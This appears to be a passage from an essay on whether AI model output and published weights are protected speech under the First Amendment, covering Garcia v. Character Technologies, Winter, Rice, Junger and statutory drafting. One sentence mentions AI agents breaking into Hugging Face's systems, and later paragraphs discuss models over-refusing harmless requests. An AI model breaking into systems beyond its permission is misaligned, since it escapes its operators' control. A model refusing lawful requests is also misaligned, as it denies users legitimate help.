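If model output is protected speech, a law that penalises developers for its content must satisfy the First Amendment. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, are inclined to think that model output is protected. They base this on the rights of a program's creators and, more importantly in their view, the rights of its users to receive information and to use the program in composing their own speech. They accept that the program itself has no rights.

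Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, disagrees that the Constitution protects what a model produces as speech. He argues that speech in the constitutional sense requires someone who is communicating. Developers build a model to be able to produce almost any sentence and don't know which one it will produce, so an answer isn't their message. It isn't the user's message either, because the user asked in order to learn the answer. Salib fears that treating outputs as protected speech would endanger safety laws against weapons and cyberattacks.

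His argument works better against developers' rights than against users'. Readers have a right to receive information even when its source has no right to free speech, as the Supreme Court recognised in 1965 for political propaganda mailed from abroad. A student can benefit from a model's explanation of a virus as she would from a book. However, protected speech is not always immune from liability. Volokh (2024) writes in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* that AI output remains subject to established exceptions to First Amendment protection, such as defamation.

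#### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia*, the company argued that the First Amendment barred the mother's lawsuit. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway left open whether the chatbot's output was speech, ruling that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was "at this stage". According to Courthouse News, she faulted the company for comparing chatbots with protected media without explaining how they were similar. But she held that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, the Free Speech Center reports.

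In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman (2025) argues that the judge was plainly wrong not to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because stringing words together is what speech means and the only real question is who is speaking. He notes that the company relied on listeners' rights, perhaps to avoid admitting that it publishes the chatbot's words, an admission that would hurt it in a defamation case.

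Goldman also attacks the ruling's distinction between defects in the app, which could support a product claim, and the ideas expressed in it. One alleged defect was that the app did not check users' ages. Goldman replies that a court can't discuss what is wrong with an app without discussing what it does, and that the government can't require age checks in any case. The second point needed qualification a month after the ruling, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to verify ages in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* says the decision probably allows age limits on erotic chatbots, but opposes wide-ranging age limits.

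FIRE filed a brief arguing that the judge had broken with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media. The defendants had no automatic right to appeal at that stage, and the case then settled. No appeals court appears to have since decided whether a model's output is protected speech.

Courts have reached different conclusions about other technology. Goldman describes *Angelilli v. Activision*, in which a federal court in Illinois rejected claims that the game platform Roblox had addicted its users, reasoning that free-speech protection does not disappear because expression is "impactful". In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful content and plan to reduce it, because this turned companies into "censors for the State". A duty to assess chatbot conversations for psychological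 harm could face the same objection. A duty to test whether a model can help build a weapon is easier to defend, though the model's help would still consist largely of words.

#### Mushrooms and murder manuals

Two older cases about books show how much depends on the publisher's role and state of mind.

The two plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) needed liver transplants after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and eating wild mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. A developer whose model misidentifies a mushroom would rely on this case. But Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia, whereas a developer's own model generates the answer. The court also suggested that software which fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product.

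In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the Fourth Circuit let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of *Hit Man*, a book whose instructions the hired killer had followed. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. The court recognised that the First Amendment might prevent liability if a publisher merely foresaw that someone would misuse its information.

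No frontier developer wants terrorists to use its model, so *Rice* offers little direct support for a duty based on carelessness. Plaintiffs do have one advantage that they lacked against Paladin, which could only publish its book or withhold it from everybody. A company that runs a closed model can stop helping one user whose messages describe a murder plan and continue to help the others.

### Published weights as speech

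SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from publishing a model's weights if they posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. EFF helped establish the main argument against such a ban in the 1990s, when it represented Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who challenged export controls on his encryption program. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a similar case, the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

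Weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as a programmer reads code, though researchers do learn from weights by running experiments on them. Courts can allow restrictions even on source code because of what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at the program's function. A court could apply the same reasoning to weights that help people make pathogens.

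An order that stops a developer from publishing model weights resembles a prior restraint, which courts generally treat as the most suspect limit on speech. Suing the developer after publication would be less suspect, but nobody can recall published weights, so the government would have an unusually good reason to act before publication.

### How a statute could limit the problem

Supporters of a duty of care can avoid much of the objection by limiting the duty to requirements that do not depend on what a model tells anyone, such as protecting weights from theft or keeping agents inside a test environment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, for example, stopping them would not have deprived any user of an answer.

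Wu's analysis also leaves room for a duty on developers. He thinks collateral censorship is a problem when lawmakers apply liability designed for speakers to companies with different incentives, but not when they aim liability specifically at the intermediary. A duty to test a model carefully before release is aimed at the intermediary, because only the developer can do that testing. The statute could still be too harsh, but lawmakers could correct this by changing the duty. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, also thinks governments can regulate digital companies without violating free speech. His proposals include making these companies information fiduciaries, with special obligations to their users.

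The most reliable limit is a catastrophe threshold. The virology student and the security researcher might still get refusals, but the distressed user would not be affected.

An exemption for speech is hard to write, because a clause that protected all model output would also protect step-by-step help with a biological weapon. The later Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act instead bars the government from enforcing the bill's duty of care based on the viewpoint users express. A similar clause in an AI statute would stop an official from penalizing a developer for its model's answers about abortion or immigration, but it would not stop the developer from making the model avoid those subjects to reduce the risk of liability.

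A legislature could address that caution more directly by making over-refusal a factor in reasonable care. SB 1047's factors concerned only how well a developer managed the risk of critical harm. If a statute also required courts to consider what lawful users would lose, a developer could defend itself by showing that a stronger filter would have blocked thousands of students. The legislature could also require developers to publish how often their models refuse harmless requests, so that the public could see whether the law was increasing over-refusal.
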